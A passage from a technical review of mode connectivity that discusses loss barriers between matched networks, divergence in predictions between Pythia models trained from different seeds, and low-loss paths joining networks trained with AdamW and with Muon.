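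There are two reasons not to dismiss the result. First, weight matching may have partly aligned the larger networks without any visible effect. A barrier near 6.5 on ImageNet means that the midpoint network performs at about chance, and partial alignment might not improve it enough to change that. Second, if the freedom to reorder were enough by itself to connect any two networks, learned matching should not have needed a good starting point. Theus and colleagues found that it did, although this could mean only that good reorderings are hard to learn.

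A control experiment would settle more than either argument. It would run the same search on two networks known to reach their answers differently, such as Lubana and colleagues' classifiers with and without the box, and check whether the barrier stays high. Neither Theus and colleagues nor Li and Shen report such a test. They also don't report matching a trained network to one trained on an unrelated task, which would show how far the search can lower the barrier between networks with little in common.

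Many of Li and Shen's pairs trained on different data, which is the nearest thing to a control. The two Pythia versions differ only in whether the training text contained duplicates. In each ViT pair, one model first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection, and the other trained only on ImageNet. The HF-1.8B models differ more, since one trained on the Pile and the other on FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages. Even with such different text, the search lowered their barrier from 7.50 to 0.55, though this is more than twice the barrier of the Pythia models of similar size. The higher barrier is consistent with the barrier partly reflecting what the networks learned, but the HF-1.8B and Pythia architectures also differ, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the data.

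The Pythia pairs may also be less independent than Li and Shen assume. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, a blog post about repeating part of Pythia's training, compared early releases of the two 2.8-billion-weight versions and found that their weights had a cosine similarity of 0.993 at step 1,000 and 0.43 at the end. Weights drawn separately would have a similarity close to 0, so the two runs almost certainly started from the same initial weights. Li and Shen did not use this size, but if the pairs they used also shared initial weights, those pairs are copies split at initialisation, with their neurons starting in the same order.

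Li and Shen conclude that networks converge to functionally similar solutions within one structured region of low loss. The barriers alone cannot support the claim of functional similarity, which requires comparing the models' predictions.

### Predictions that diverge between seeds

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, made that comparison for Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights. For each context, a language model gives every possible next token $s$ a probability. They measured how far the probabilities $p$ of one model are from the probabilities $q$ of another with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

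$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 80% and 20% and the other gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.19. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over 4,662 tokens of text and over pairs of models trained from different seeds, and found four phases in training.

| Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models are doing |
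|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Steady | Giving all tokens nearly equal probability |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Learning how common each token is, regardless of context |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Starting to use context, each in its own way |
| 2,000 onwards | Falls slowly | Settling, as induction heads form |

The models' loss fell throughout, so in the third phase they were improving while growing further apart. In the last phase, larger models converged again faster. The smallest models never converged again, and finished about as far apart as they were before training. Models trained from different seeds also differed more on rare tokens than on common ones, and more on nouns, verbs and adjectives than on words such as "the" and "of". For rare tokens, the divergence was larger at the end of training than at the start. A loss averaged over all tokens gives rare ones little weight,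 so measuring the barrier in that loss could easily miss these differences.

The two studies share some model sizes but no training runs, so their results can be compared only by size. Fehlauer and colleagues used five runs from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which trained nine new copies of each of five Pythia sizes on the standard Pile, with new initial weights and data orders. Li and Shen paired the original run at each size with the one trained on the Pile with duplicates removed. The 14-million-weight pair had the highest barrier of any Pythia pair, which fits Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that the smallest models never reconverge. The results otherwise match poorly, because the 70-million-weight pair had the lowest barrier, 0.06, while Fehlauer and colleagues found that agreement improves with size.

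Models of the same size can also get similar scores but answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests was consistent across seeds, apart from two runs whose loss had spiked during training. They compared individual answers using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two science tests, kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then settled at about 0.5 for the rest of training. For questions with four equally common answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions.

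These runs would be a cleaner test of Li and Shen's method than the pairs used in their paper, because the runs share an architecture and training text and clearly have separate initializations. Matching the runs would make it possible to compare each pair's barrier directly with its divergence.

### Networks trained with AdamW and Muon

*Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies endpoints trained with different optimisers. The team trained GPT-2-style models with about 30 to 50 million weights on five text datasets, using either AdamW, a standard optimiser for language models, or the newer Muon. Muon adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that it has about the same strength in every direction. As a result, the trained weight matrices have more even singular values with Muon than with AdamW, which leaves a few much larger than the rest.

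Zhang and colleagues first repeated Theus and colleagues' matching on pairs trained with the same optimiser, using five seeds. Barriers along the straight line ranged from 0.26 to 0.45 for AdamW and from 0.18 to 0.43 for Muon. On BookCorpus the AdamW barrier was 0.34, close to the 0.41 that Theus and colleagues found, so learned matching leaves a consistent barrier between small language models. When Zhang and colleagues allowed the path one bend, as Garipov and colleagues had done, no average barrier exceeded 0.06.

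A bent path also joined AdamW networks to Muon networks. In one example, the loss was 3.51 at the AdamW end and 3.48 at the Muon end, and it never exceeded 3.55 at the reported points. The change in the weights was tracked with the stable rank, $\sum_i\sigma_i^2/\sigma_{\max}^2$, where the $\sigma_i$ are a matrix's singular values. The stable rank is 100 for a matrix with 100 equal singular values, and close to 1 if a single value dominates. In the feed-forward matrix examined, it rose steadily along the path from 60.6 to 139.9. It stayed roughly constant between two networks trained with the same optimiser.

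The AdamW and Muon networks did not reach the same endpoint in the strictest sense. Their feed-forward matrices have different singular values, and reordering neurons or rotating the residual stream leaves singular values unchanged, so neither change could turn one network into the other. A path of low loss still connects them. It is unknown whether they also process text differently, because Zhang and colleagues compared weights and losses rather than mechanisms.

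However, networks along the path generalised differently. On a path between a model trained with AdamW and one trained with Muon, both on enwik8 (a dataset of Wikipedia text), the intermediate networks did better on a collection of stories than expected from averaging the two end models' losses.

For networks with one hidden ReLU layer, Zhang and colleagues prove that the choice of optimiser can matter more. Earlier theory shows that AdamW with weight decay, if it converges, ends at weights whose largest entry is below a fixed limit, while Muon limits the largest singular value. In a wide enough layer, the zero-loss solutions within either limit form a single connected set. For a layer with only two neurons, however, they construct a dataset for which the AdamW and Muon solutions lie in separate pieces of the zero-loss region. Every path between them, straight or curved, reaches a squared-error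 loss of at least 1/2.
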